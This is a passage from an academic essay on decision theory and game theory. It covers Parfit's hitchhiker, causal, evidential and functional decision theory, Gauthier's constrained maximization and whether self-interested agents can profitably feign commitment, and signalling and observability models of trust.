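| She does not | 12.5% | 13.25% |

Learning that she had made the vow would raise her expected payoff by about $612,000, even after subtracting the $1,000 that trustworthy people later pay, so EDT recommends making it. CDT gives the vow no value because it influences nobody, and would advise against it if making it were even slightly inconvenient.

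If she knows her own type, the vow has no value under EDT either. A hitchhiker who knows she is trustworthy has a 99% chance of a lift with or without it, and one who knows she isn't has a 1% chance. So the vow can matter under EDT only if she doesn't know her own character until she sees what she does. Eells objected that the smoking case is contrived because it requires the same ignorance, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. They add that if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. Likewise, if every evidential decision theorist made the vow because it was good news, making it would give none of them evidence about their own type.

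The tickle defence also threatens EDT's best result. If the driver judges people only by traits they can already observe in themselves, a hitchhiker with good self-knowledge would learn nothing about the verdict from authorising the payment, so EDT would advise her to keep the $1,000. The $989,000 calculation holds only if her act is evidence about the verdict beyond what she already knows about herself. That is plausible if the driver predicts the final act, but less so if the driver only reads her character. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a version of EDT built on the tickle defence recommends smoking, but also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers dispute whether self-knowledge always makes EDT agree with CDT. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Simon Huttegger's attempt to reconcile the theories through a model of how agents deliberate, and argues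 that it needs further questionable assumptions.

EDT can recommend paying for good news even to an agent who knows herself perfectly. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these is true: the house is free of termites and she will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or the house has termites and she won't pay. Once the letter arrives, paying means there are no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But people who would pay have termites just as often as people who would refuse. They just receive the letter only when their houses are free of termites. The hitchhiker who pays before the verdict at least belongs to a group that drivers rescue more often.

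### Complying without a device

In functional decision theory (FDT), the hitchhiker treats her decision as also determining what the driver's model of her does, so FDT recommends paying in both versions of the story. At the cash machine, she assigns a value of $989,010 (0.99 × $999,000) to a decision procedure that pays and $10,000 to one that refuses. She supposes that if she refused, she would probably still be in the desert, even though she can see that she is in the city.

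MacDermott and his co-authors show that this advice combines two separate ideas. One is a broader notion of dependence, on which a person's choice can settle what an accurate model of her does. The other is "updatelessness", which means choosing the best rule to follow without conditioning on what one has since observed. Their results for the two Newcomb problems carry over to the hitchhiker:

| | Verdict unknown | Verdict known |
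|---|---|---|
| CDT | reneges | reneges |
| EDT | pays | reneges |
| Updateless CDT | pays | pays |
| Updateless EDT | pays | pays |
| FDT | pays | pays |

Updatelessness alone is enough to make the hitchhiker pay in the city. An updateless causal decision theorist keeps the ordinary notion of cause and effect, and follows the rule that would have had the best effects if she had adopted it before the driver looked at her. She still defects against an exact twin in a prisoner's dilemma, where FDT recommends cooperating, because adopting a rule herself does not physically cause her twin to adopt it.

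FDT's broader notion of dependence is hard to apply in practice. A causal decision theorist can learn about causes from experiments, at least in principle, but nobody has a general method for discovering what depends on the output of a decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

FDT does not recommend keeping every promise either, only those where being trustworthy is worth more than the chance of fooling the detector. It compares a procedure that pays with one that refuses, just as one would compare a free commitment device with free pretence. If the driver asks for $990,000, reneging again does slightly better. A follower of FDT would then promise to pay, hope the driver mistakenly believed her, and keep the money.

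### Costless commitment in an evolving population

Topper calls the advantage of FDT "costless commitment", because FDT's followers need neither the money for a commitment device nor the chance to arrange one in time. Topper works through a hitchhiker case in which the driver is right only 70% of the time. If death counts as a loss of $1,000,000, the expected loss is $700,000 under CDT and $300,700 under FDT.

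To test whether this advantage would spread, Topper simulated a population of 10,000 agents playing one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Each player got 7 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents always cooperated, a third always defected, and a third followed FDT. The defectors represented causal decision theorists, since CDT recommends defecting in this game whatever the other player is like. Before each game, every agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was correct 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperated when the signal showed another FDT agent, whose choice they expected to match their own, and defected otherwise.

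In the first generation, an FDT agent could expect 6.8 per game, a defector 6.1 and an unconditional cooperator 3.1. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the agents reproduced and 1% died, with high scorers more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. A further 0.1% switched type at random. The FDT agents came to dominate the population.

When the signal was at most 60% accurate, FDT agents never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they defected and spread at the same rate as the defectors. At around 65% accuracy, they eventually took over. They did so even when they started as a small minority, though more slowly and only because random switching kept adding to their numbers. Without random switching, a population that began with about nine defectors for each FDT agent stayed near that ratio.

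Topper ran a similar contest on the transparent Newcomb problem, with 3,000 agents split evenly between CDT and FDT. The large reward was 10,000, the small one was 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. FDT spread so quickly that after 200 generations the result was the same even when all the agents started as CDT. In six further runs with random rewards and random accuracy above 50%, FDT quickly dominated in three. The lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. When the predictor is too inaccurate for the given rewards, FDT also recommends taking both boxes, so it has no advantage.

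These simulations support the claim that agents do better when others can correctly recognise them as cooperators. They provide much less evidence about feigned commitment, because Topper gave agents no way to feign it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector passed for an FDT agent 5% of the time, whatever it did. A real causal decision theorist would look for ways to raise that figure, or would buy a commitment device if one were cheap enough. Topper also left out EDT, citing its problems and unpopularity. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an EDT agent would have done exactly as badly as a CDT agent.

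### Is paying in the city a plain loss?

The main objection to FDT is about the moment of payment, when the hitchhiker knows what each act will bring her. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of her situation and of the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. The hitchhiker violates this principle if she pays the driver, because she chooses $999,000 when she could have $1,000,000.

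MacAskill makes the drawback more vivid with a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there after predicting that she would choose the right-hand box, and such predictions fail only once in a trillion trillion times. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, because if her decision procedure chose the left-hand box, the predictor would almost certainly have left it empty.

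This is a good rule to adopt in advance, because it saves $100 at a risk of death so small that a person would have to value her life at more than $100 trillion trillion to turn it down. But the person in the story can already see the bomb, and following the rule no longer gains her anything worth having. The hitchhiker loses far less, only $1,000, but the choice has the same structure. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay but the person facing the bomb shouldn't follow the rule has to explain the difference.

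*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post about ideas popular on the online forum LessWrong, suggests treating FDT as a theory of what to commit oneself to instead of a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it is good to bind oneself in advance in cases like the hitchhiker's. The post recommends doing this once for all such cases, through a "great commitment" to act from now on as one would have wanted to bind oneself to act. In the city, the hitchhiker can then agree with MacAskill that paying is irrational and pay anyway, because she made the commitment before she went into the desert. Likewise, in a slightly altered version of Bomb, the post describes the person weeping, pacing for an hour, and finally taking the bomb out of loyalty to her past self.

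This reading removes much of the dispute with CDT, which also recommends committing before the detector looks. Not every supporter of FDT accepts it. Wei Dai, who developed updateless decision theory, objected in the comments that the reading gives up the word "rational" too easily, and that the aim should be an account on which people always do what is rational. The post's author replied that rationality might have two sides, choosing and commitment, but also admitted to preferring a different framing and to doubting that this one ultimately works.

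A more practical difficulty is whether anyone can make the great commitment just by deciding to. The post compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early, which often works. But there is usually still a reason to get up when morning comes, whereas a hitchhiker who cares only about her own money has no reason to pay the driver once she has been rescued. Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests that she can't form the intention to pay if she foresees this. The post treats the commitment as a deep psychological change, and leaves open the empirical question of how far a person could follow it when her life was at stake. If the change is real, the hitchhiker has an easy way to commit herself, but if it wears off at the cash machine, she was never committed, even if her promise was sincere.

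## Can a self-interested agent pass for one who keeps agreements?

The idea of binding oneself once, for every case of a certain kind, is older than functional decision theory. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to base morality on it by showing that an agent who cares only about her own goals has reason to become someone who keeps fair agreements, even when breaking one would serve those goals better. His opponent is the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who holds that one should sometimes break a promise after the other side has kept its own, as the hitchhiker does if she keeps her $1,000 in the city.

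According to the argument Darwall (1986) presents in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, the theory that one should always maximize one's own utility is in a way self-defeating. People who follow it do worse by its own standard, because others often won't make agreements with them. An agent who could feign commitment would avoid this problem, because she could keep maximizing her utility and still get agreements by looking like someone who keeps them.

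### Two dispositions

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever benefits her most at the time. A constrained maximizer does her part in an arrangement if it is fair, it benefits everyone, and she expects the others to do theirs. Otherwise, she acts as a straightforward maximizer would.

In repeated games, a self-interested agent (a "straightforward maximizer") can be hard to tell apart from one who keeps agreements (a "constrained maximizer"). McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that both may play tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. If the players know which round is last, the straightforward maximizer defects in it, while the constrained maximizer still cooperates with a partner she takes to be constrained.

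The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) treats the choice between the dispositions as a game played before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma's payoffs are 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If the players are transparent, meaning each can see the other's disposition, a player's payoffs from each disposition are as follows.

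| | The other is constrained | The other is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **You are constrained** | 2 | 1 |
| **You are straightforward** | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs of 3 and 0 no longer occur, because nobody can exploit a partner who sees the defection coming. A constrained player never does worse than an unconstrained one, and does better when the other player is constrained too. McClennen attributes the constrained maximizer's advantage to the opportunities her disposition opens up, since she would still get more by defecting once she has a cooperating partner.

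A causal decision theorist can accept this as advice about what kind of agent to become before her partner assesses her. Gauthier also claims that it is rational to cooperate when the time comes, which she rejects.

Gauthier considers the opposing argument that straightforward maximization is better because a straightforward maximizer gets at least as much as a constrained one, whatever the others do. He replies that among transparent agents, what the others do depends on one's own disposition. Sobel (1993) criticizes both arguments in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*. One of his examples is a prisoner's dilemma with three players, Row, Column and Level, in which confessing is always better for the player who does it. Row gets 3 if only Level confesses, compared with 2 if everybody does. Row and Column are constrained maximizers, so they stay silent, while Level is a straightforward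 maximizer and confesses. Level therefore benefits from the arrangement without helping to maintain it, and doesn't need to feign anything.

### How well agents must read each other

Gauthier assumes that real people are translucent rather than transparent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. Constrained maximizers will then sometimes fail to recognise each other, and will sometimes trust a straightforward maximizer by mistake.

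To find out when constraint still pays, he scales the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1 and cooperating with a defector is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth u'' and mutual defection is worth u', with u'' larger than u'. Three more quantities matter:

- p is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained one wins her cooperation and exploits her.
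- r is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

Both types get u' when nobody cooperates, so that can serve as a baseline. A constrained maximizer meets another one with probability r, and with probability p she then gains u'' − u' over the baseline. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and with probability q she then loses u'. A straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one with probability r, and with probability q he gains 1 − u'. Their expected payoffs are:

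Constrained: u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)qu'

Straightforward: u' + rq(1 − u')

Subtracting u' from both and dividing by rq(u'' − u') gives the condition under which constraint pays:

p/q > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/(r(u'' − u'))

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second term reflects the danger of meeting exploiters, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

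If u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 2 + (1 − r)/r. The table shows how many times more likely mutual recognition must be than exploitation.

| Share of constrained maximizers (r) | Constraint pays if p/q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 9/10 | 2.1 |
| 1/2 | 3 |
| 1/4 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 11 |
| 1/100 | 101 |

Noah Topper's simulated prisoner's dilemma has these same payoffs on a different scale, since 10, 7, 4 and 1 are evenly spaced too.

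Gauthier argued in an earlier essay that constrained maximizers expect more than straightforward maximizers because they can sometimes make and keep an agreement, while straightforward maximizers never can. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this, adding that their chance of cooperating must be large enough to outweigh the losses from occasional exploitation. According to its notes, each player's ability to detect dispositions must also be common knowledge. Detecting well is of limited use to a constrained maximizer if her partner doesn't know how well she does it, since his choice depends on what he expects from her.

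Constrained maximizers can also exploit each other by accident, if one recognises the other but goes unrecognised herself. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extends Gauthier's argument to allow for accidental exploitation. Its effect depends on the payoffs. Suppose each player judges the other independently, accepting constrained maximizers with probability t and straightforward ones with probability f, and cooperates with anyone she accepts. Two constrained maximizers then both cooperate with probability t², but each is as likely to profit from a one-sided mistake as to suffer from it. With u' = 1/3 and u'' = 2/3, a constrained maximizer's average payoff against another one comes to 1/3 + t/3, and the condition becomes

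t/f > 2 + (1 − r)/r

The thresholds in the table therefore stay the same, with t/f in place of p/q. In this example, accidental exploitation slightly strengthens the case for constraint, because a one-sided mistake gives the two players an average of 1/2, while mutual defection gives them only 1/3.

Franssen raises a more serious difficulty about r. He thinks Gauthier's argument applies only to a single chooser entering a population of people who follow fixed rules. When two rational agents meet, each has to work out what the other will choose, and Franssen finds that both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. This is hard partly because the threshold in the formula grows without limit as r approaches zero, so an agent who expects everyone else to be a straightforward maximizer has no reason to be the first to change.

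### A third option

Gauthier gives the agent two options, but she might also try to look constrained and then defect. The formula treats q as a fact about the population, but an individual can try to raise her own chance of passing. If she never intends to cooperate, each percentage point she adds is worth r(1 − u')/100 to her. She should keep improving her disguise until a further improvement would lose her more than it gains.

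If half the agents in a population are constrained, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the ratio of p to q is 9. This is well above the threshold of 3, so Gauthier's condition holds. The expected payoffs, before any deduction for disguise, are as follows.

| Disposition | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Straightforward, with no disguise (passes 10% of the time) | 0.367 |
| Constrained | 0.467 |
| Feigned constraint that passes 40% of the time | 0.467 |
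| Feigned constraint that passes 90% of the time | 0.633 |

A pretender who fails more often than she succeeds can do as well as someone who is really constrained, because exploiting a partner gains her 2/3 over mutual defection, while cooperating with one gains only 1/3. The hitchhiker, who would have lost little by keeping the promise, had to be far more convincing.

These calculations apply when only one agent improves her disguise. If all the straightforward maximizers raised their chance of passing to 30%, p/q would fall to 3, and constraint would no longer be advantageous for anyone in this population. Gauthier's condition can therefore hold for a population while one talented pretender has reason to ignore it, and it can stop holding if enough others copy her.

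*A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* counts Sayre-McCord, who wrote *Deception and Reasons to Be Moral* (1989), among the many interpreters who read repeated encounters into Gauthier's argument about translucency. Repetition makes pretence harder, since partners can learn from an agent's past conduct. But it also gives a straightforward maximizer a reason to keep agreements for the sake of her reputation, so it does not show that she should change her disposition.

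The same paper argues that Gauthier's straightforward maximizer is oddly short-sighted because he assumes that nothing he does can affect how likely others are to cooperate. The paper defines a more capable maximizer as a conditional cooperator who defects only when doing so will not make others less likely to cooperate. Such an agent would keep most of her agreements and break those she could break unnoticed, much like Parfit's person who only appears trustworthy.

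MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, describes how an agent could exploit a partner without pretending. Suppose that the agent sincerely acquires the constrained disposition, and that her partner sees it and cooperates first. She no longer benefits from the disposition, so the reasoning that led her to acquire it now supports replacing it with the disposition to defect. The partner's trust is reasonable only if the partner knows that the constrained disposition will last until the agent acts.

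### More dispositions than two

The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a rival disposition to constrained maximization, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma calls reciprocal cooperation. A constrained maximizer cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return and would also defect if she defected.

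Danielson treats dispositions as designs for agents, and wrote computer programs that approximate both of these. Using Gauthier's payoffs, they score as follows.

| Opponent | Constrained maximizer gets | Reciprocal cooperator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2/3 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Constrained maximizer | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A reciprocal cooperator differs from a constrained maximizer only against people who cooperate unconditionally. She takes advantage of them, whereas a constrained maximizer deals fairly with them. She doesn't need to hide her intention, because these people would cooperate even if they knew it. She really does cooperate with any opponent in the table whose cooperation depends on hers.

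This is awkward for Gauthier, because if agents should have whichever disposition benefits them most, they should prefer Danielson's reciprocal cooperation wherever there are unconditional cooperators to exploit. But a reciprocal cooperator is committed to cooperating with partners who insist on it, so her success does not show that pretending is better than real commitment. She might have to feign fairness, however, if constrained maximizers began refusing to cooperate with anyone who exploited unconditional cooperators.

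Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, objects that Gauthier's game leaves out other possible dispositions, such as cooperating with both of Gauthier's types or only with straightforward maximizers. Once these are allowed, the original two are incomplete, because they don't specify how to respond to the new ones. Completing them creates further dispositions, and responses to those must then be specified too.

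Wärneryd proves that this process cannot end if strategies are perfectly observable. Suppose someone had listed every possible rule for responding to the other player's rule. We can then define a new rule that, when it meets any rule on the list, does the opposite of what that rule does when it meets itself. The new rule differs from each listed rule in how it responds to that rule, so the list was incomplete. Therefore, no game can let players see each other's complete strategies and respond to them in any way they like.

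Players can still cooperate if they can see only what broad class the other's strategy belongs to. In one of Wärneryd's examples, class A contains the strategies that cooperate with class A, and class B contains those that defect against class A. If both players cooperate with class A and defect against class B, they cooperate with each other, and this is an equilibrium because neither can gain by switching strategies. Each player needs to know only how the other's strategy treats a cooperator.

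Players in this example cannot feign commitment, because a rule that defects against class A belongs to class B by definition, and the players always see the class correctly. Wärneryd acknowledges that if players reported their own strategies instead, they would have an incentive to lie, and the construction would fail. He also doubts that evolution would favour traits that reliably reveal how a person makes decisions.

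### Can pretence be made unprofitable?

Some of Gauthier's remarks seem to rule out the third option. He denies that constrained maximization is merely straightforward maximization "in its most effective disguise", and holds that only a truly honest person can expect the full benefits of honesty. McClennen grants that an agent would most like her partner to trust her while she defects, but assumes that transparency makes this impossible. This is correct for transparent agents, who by definition cannot hide their dispositions, but it gives a translucent agent no reason to forgo a disguise that often works.

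A better reply is that keeping up a disguise lowers the pretender's payoff. In the earlier example, passing 90% of the time is worth 0.633 and being constrained is worth 0.467, so the pretender comes out ahead only if her disguise reduces her payoff by less than 1/6 per game, which is half the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. An anxious person who has to rehearse every lie might well lose more than this, and would then do better to become constrained if she could change without loss.

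This reply answers the objection for agents who are bad at deception, without assuming that all disguises fail, but it does not answer it for skilled deceivers. How well it works in practice depends on how well people read each other. The laboratory results in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* are discouraging, because when no institution screened people, those who intended to defect were more likely to win partners than those who intended to cooperate.

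How hard it is to pretend also depends on the audience. A pretender may find trusting people easy to fool and experienced people very hard to fool. If she can tell them apart, she does best to cooperate with those who would see through her and exploit the rest. In a mixed population, this can work better than always being honest or always pretending. Gauthier's argument then gives her a reason to keep agreements only with people who are good at detecting cheats, which is much less than he wanted from a theory of morality.

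Constrained maximizers could respond by improving their detection, since every reduction in q makes exploitation rarer. With the payoffs used above, lowering q by one percentage point is worth (1 − r)/300 to a constrained maximizer, while raising her own chance of passing by one point is worth 2r/300 to a pretender. When half the population is constrained, the pretender therefore gains twice as much from a one-point improvement. The constrained maximizer has the stronger incentive only if less than a third of the population is constrained, because pretenders are then common and have few people to exploit.

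Better detection can therefore answer the objection if it takes little enough effort or if deception is hard enough. The prospect of better detection is not enough by itself, because pretenders also have an incentive to get better at deceiving. Suspicion can also reduce p, because a constrained maximizer who becomes harder to fool may start to reject other constrained maximizers.

### Would a constrained agent want to cheat?

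MacIntosh tries to remove the later temptation to defect. He sees two ways to understand the constrained disposition. It might be a permanent mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever she wants at the time. Her partner can then rely on her, but MacIntosh doubts that her cooperation is voluntary or rational. The disposition might instead be a change in what she wants. She would come to prefer cooperating with people who share this preference, and the preference would be strong enough to outweigh what she would gain by defecting.

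MacIntosh favours the change in preferences. After it, an agent cooperates because she now most wants to, so she has no reason to drop the disposition once her partner has cooperated. The new preference also gives her some protection, since she wants to cooperate only with people who share it. The drawback is that she is no longer constrained in Gauthier's sense, because she is still maximizing her utility, but with different preferences. Keeping her agreement therefore maximizes her utility now, although it would not have done so before the change.

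This answers the worry about an agent who is sincere at first and changes back later, but it does not show why she should acquire the new preference when she could pretend to have it. In arguing that she should acquire it, MacIntosh assumes that other people can know her psychological character, because only then does the preference itself win their cooperation. While she still has her original preferences, she will compare acquiring the new one with pretending. If pretending works 90% of the time and does not itself lower her payoff, the figures above give her 0.633 for pretending and 0.467 for acquiring the preference, so she has no reason to change what she wants.

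### Can a disposition make its acts rational?

Gauthier also argues that if a disposition is rational, the acts it produces are rational too. He applies utility maximization to dispositions, and judges particular choices by whether they follow from the best disposition. On this view, a constrained maximizer who cooperates with a partner she could safely exploit acts rationally, even though she knows another act would give her more utility. According to a later paper by MacIntosh, Gauthier's 1984 theory covered both promises to cooperate and threats to retaliate, but his 1994 theory covered only promises.

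Parfit's man who takes a drug to defeat a robber is a counterexample to the general principle that it is rational to act on a disposition it was rational to adopt. It is rational for him to make himself temporarily irrational, but this does not make it rational to beg for more torture while drugged. MacIntosh adds that even if the principle is true, it does not clearly support cooperation. Once her partner has cooperated, the agent's best disposition is straightforward maximization, which leads her to defect.

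Dean (1997), in *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, defends Gauthier without claiming that acts inherit their rationality. He separates the aim of a theory of rationality from the policy for achieving it. If the aim is to satisfy one's preferences, and constrained maximization does this best in dealings with others, then it is the right policy to act on. Dean thinks it perverse to say that a policy becomes wrong merely because the situation it was designed for has arisen, so in his view a constrained maximizer has no reason to abandon her policy once her partner has cooperated.

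Neither defence applies to an agent who never adopts constrained maximization. Both assume that it is the best disposition or policy available, which the feigning objection disputes. If an agent does better by looking constrained and defecting, then her betrayals are rational under Gauthier's principle, and under Dean's approach she should pretend, because that policy best serves her aim.

Dean observes that an agent gets the chance to exploit a partner only if the partner has misread her. He expects some people to take this as favouring constraint, because straightforward maximizers miss the benefits of cooperation even when everyone reads everyone else perfectly, but he leaves the question open. A translucent agent's only reason to pretend is that partners may misread her. Dean accepts that if people became much less translucent, straightforward maximization could become the right policy.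 Gauthier makes a similar concession about an extreme case, Plato's ring of Gyges, which makes its wearer invisible. MacIntosh notes that, according to Gauthier, a purely self-interested person whose ring let him deceive others and escape all punishment would have no reason to behave fairly.

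## What happens when the observer expects pretence?

A driver who knows that some hitchhikers put on a show doesn't have to trust everyone who looks sincere. He has time and money at stake, so he is a player in the game as well as a detector. Suppose a share m of hitchhikers are committed to paying, and all the others feign commitment. The driver gains g by taking a committed hitchhiker and loses l by taking a pretender. Committed hitchhikers pass his inspection with probability t and pretenders with probability f, so trusting the people who pass is worthwhile if

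m·t·g ≥ (1 − m)·f·l

If the trip costs him $100 in fuel and time, g is $900 and l is $100. With t = 0.99 and f = 0.01, he should trust the people who pass as long as at least one hitchhiker in 892 is committed. A much worse judge of faces, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.4, should trust them if at least about 7% are committed.

If enough hitchhikers are committed, it can make sense for the driver to take even those who fail the inspection. With the better driver's figures, the threshold is about 92%. Above that, he gives everyone a lift without looking at their faces, and a pretender's chance of a lift rises from 1% to 100%.

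When very few hitchhikers are committed, the driver trusts nobody and pretending is useless. A better detector can then help the pretenders. Suppose g and l are equal and 20% of hitchhikers are committed, so that trust pays only if t is at least four times f. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the driver picks up nobody. If he learns to read faces better and f falls to 0.2, he starts to trust the people who pass, and a pretender's chance of a lift rises from zero to 20%.

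Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, found a similar effect in a model they apply to computer security. A sender with private information sends a message, and a detector sounds an alarm more often when the message is false than when it is true. In some of their numerical results, deceptive senders did better when the detector was highly accurate. They also proved that detectors designed mainly to catch lies encourage more honesty than those designed mainly to avoid false alarms.

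### How much pretence can trust survive?

Uncommitted hitchhikers can choose whether to pretend, and their choice depends on how drivers treat people who look sincere. Economists model such situations as signalling games and look for equilibria, in which neither side would gain by changing its strategy alone. In a separating equilibrium, committed and uncommitted people send different signals, so the observer can tell them apart. In a pooling equilibrium, they send the same signals, so the observer learns nothing from them. In a partially separating equilibrium, some of the uncommitted imitate the committed, so the signal is informative but not conclusive.

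Pawlick and colleagues show that their game has no separating equilibrium. In their model, the choice of message doesn't itself affect payoffs, and the sender always wants the receiver to guess wrong, so if messages revealed the truth, every sender would want to switch to the other message. A hitchhiker's bare promise has the same weakness, because if drivers trusted everyone who promised to pay, every hitchhiker would promise.

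Partial separation is possible if pretending takes some effort. Suppose 10% of hitchhikers are committed, g equals l, t is 0.9 and f is 0.5. A pretender gains 10 if she is accepted and loses 1 through the effort of pretending, while committed people look sincere without effort.

If all the uncommitted pretended, pretenders would outnumber committed people by five to one among those who passed. The driver would trust nobody, and each pretender would have wasted her effort. But if nobody pretended, he would trust everyone who passed, and pretending would be worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. In equilibrium, one in five of the uncommitted pretend, which leaves the driver indifferent between trusting and not trusting those who pass. He trusts them one time in five, so pretending is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 0.

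Pretenders therefore gain nothing on average once the driver has adjusted to them. They also reduce a committed hitchhiker's chance of a lift from 90% to 18%. Even so, a causal decision theorist would rather be committed than pretend if the commitment device costs little enough. If paying the driver costs her 1, real commitment is worth 0.18 × 9 = 1.62 to her before she pays for the device, while pretending is worth zero. If pretending took no effort, the driver would trust nobody in any equilibrium.

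### Why lies need a price and truths do not

Biologists have studied a similar problem in animals. According to the "handicap principle", which Amotz Zahavi proposed to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail, a signal is reliable because it is wasteful. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, show that the waste is unnecessary, because honesty requires false signals to harm the sender but doesn't require true ones to.

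In Lachmann and colleagues' simplest example, animals signal how strong they are. An animal can signal any strength up to its true strength without penalty, but signalling more is fatal. Every animal therefore signals its true strength and incurs no penalty. Lachmann and colleagues prove that milder penalties also keep signals honest, provided that the penalty rises steeply enough around the truth. A researcher who measured only the penalties that honest animals incur could therefore miss what keeps them honest.

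In the hitchhiking example, a pretender who passes half the time expects to gain 5 from being trusted, so pretending would have to lower their payoff by at least 5 to deter everyone who isn't committed. Committed hitchhikers could still look sincere without losing anything.

The audience can punish lying. Male sparrows have black bibs that indicate how well they fight. A bib takes little effort to grow, but other sparrows attack birds that exaggerate. This deters lying because a sparrow can check the claim by starting a fight, whereas a peahen cannot check a peacock's genetic quality before she mates. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect signals that take little effort where the two sides' interests coincide or the audience can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. They list one-time encounters among the situations where they expect humans to use costly signals, and the encounter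 in the desert happens only once.

Punishment by the audience has a drawback if the audience makes mistakes. Sparrows that often misread bibs would get into damaging fights even if every bib were honest, so honest signallers benefit from being easy to read. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues later developed the idea in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023), which attributes honesty to the trade-offs that signallers face.

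A deposit that the hitchhiker forfeits if she doesn't pay has the right cost structure, because it costs nothing to anyone who keeps her word. A large enough deposit is also a commitment device, so her promise is real, not feigned.

### Can a commitment survive a blurred view?

Schelling's house buyer needed the seller to see his bet. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, examined what happens when the other side's view of a commitment is slightly imperfect. In his example, a leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

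| | Follower replies S | Follower replies C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. If he can't see her choice, they both play C and she gets 4. If he sees it perfectly, his best response is to copy it, so she plays S and gets 5. She would get the most, 6, if she played C while he believed she had played S.

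Suppose the follower sees a signal of the leader's move that is right 99% of the time, and he is certain the leader will play S. If the signal indicates C, he will treat it as an error and still reply with S. The leader can then switch to C without changing the follower's reply and get 6, so the follower was wrong to be certain. If neither player randomizes, the only equilibrium is for both to play C. Bagwell concluded that even slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage.

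The problem arises because the follower trusts the leader, not because he trusts the signal. If he copied every signal, the leader would do better by playing S, which would yield 4.98 on average, than by playing C, which would yield 4.02.

In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, pointed out that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. When the noise is small, the game also has an equilibrium in which the leader nearly always plays S. With 1% noise, she plays S 99% of the time. When the follower sees a signal of C, it is then equally likely that she played C or that she played S and was misread. He is therefore indifferent between his replies, and plays S about 49% of the time. After a signal of S, he always plays S.

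The follower's leniency leaves the leader indifferent between S and C, so she has no reason to deviate. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) gives formulas for a similar game that also fit Bagwell's payoffs. The following figures come from those formulas.

| Accuracy of the signal | Leader plays S | Follower replies S to a C signal | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
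| 99% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 90% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.875 |
| 75% | 75% | 0% | 4.5 |

Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria at each level of accuracy and found that this equilibrium disappears when accuracy falls just below 75%. A third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely plays S, exists alongside it.

In the first row of the table, the signal is wrong only 1% of the time, yet a leader who plays C gets the reply she wants about 49.5% of the time. The follower has to give that reply to many bad signals because half of them come from leaders who played S. A detector's accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to f when someone decides how to act on its readings.

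Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a selection method that picks the equilibrium close to full commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (2001) replied that almost all the learning and evolutionary processes they examined leave Bagwell's equilibrium possible. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that small noise preserves at least one of the outcomes of perfect observation, as long as the payoffs contain no special coincidences such as exact ties.

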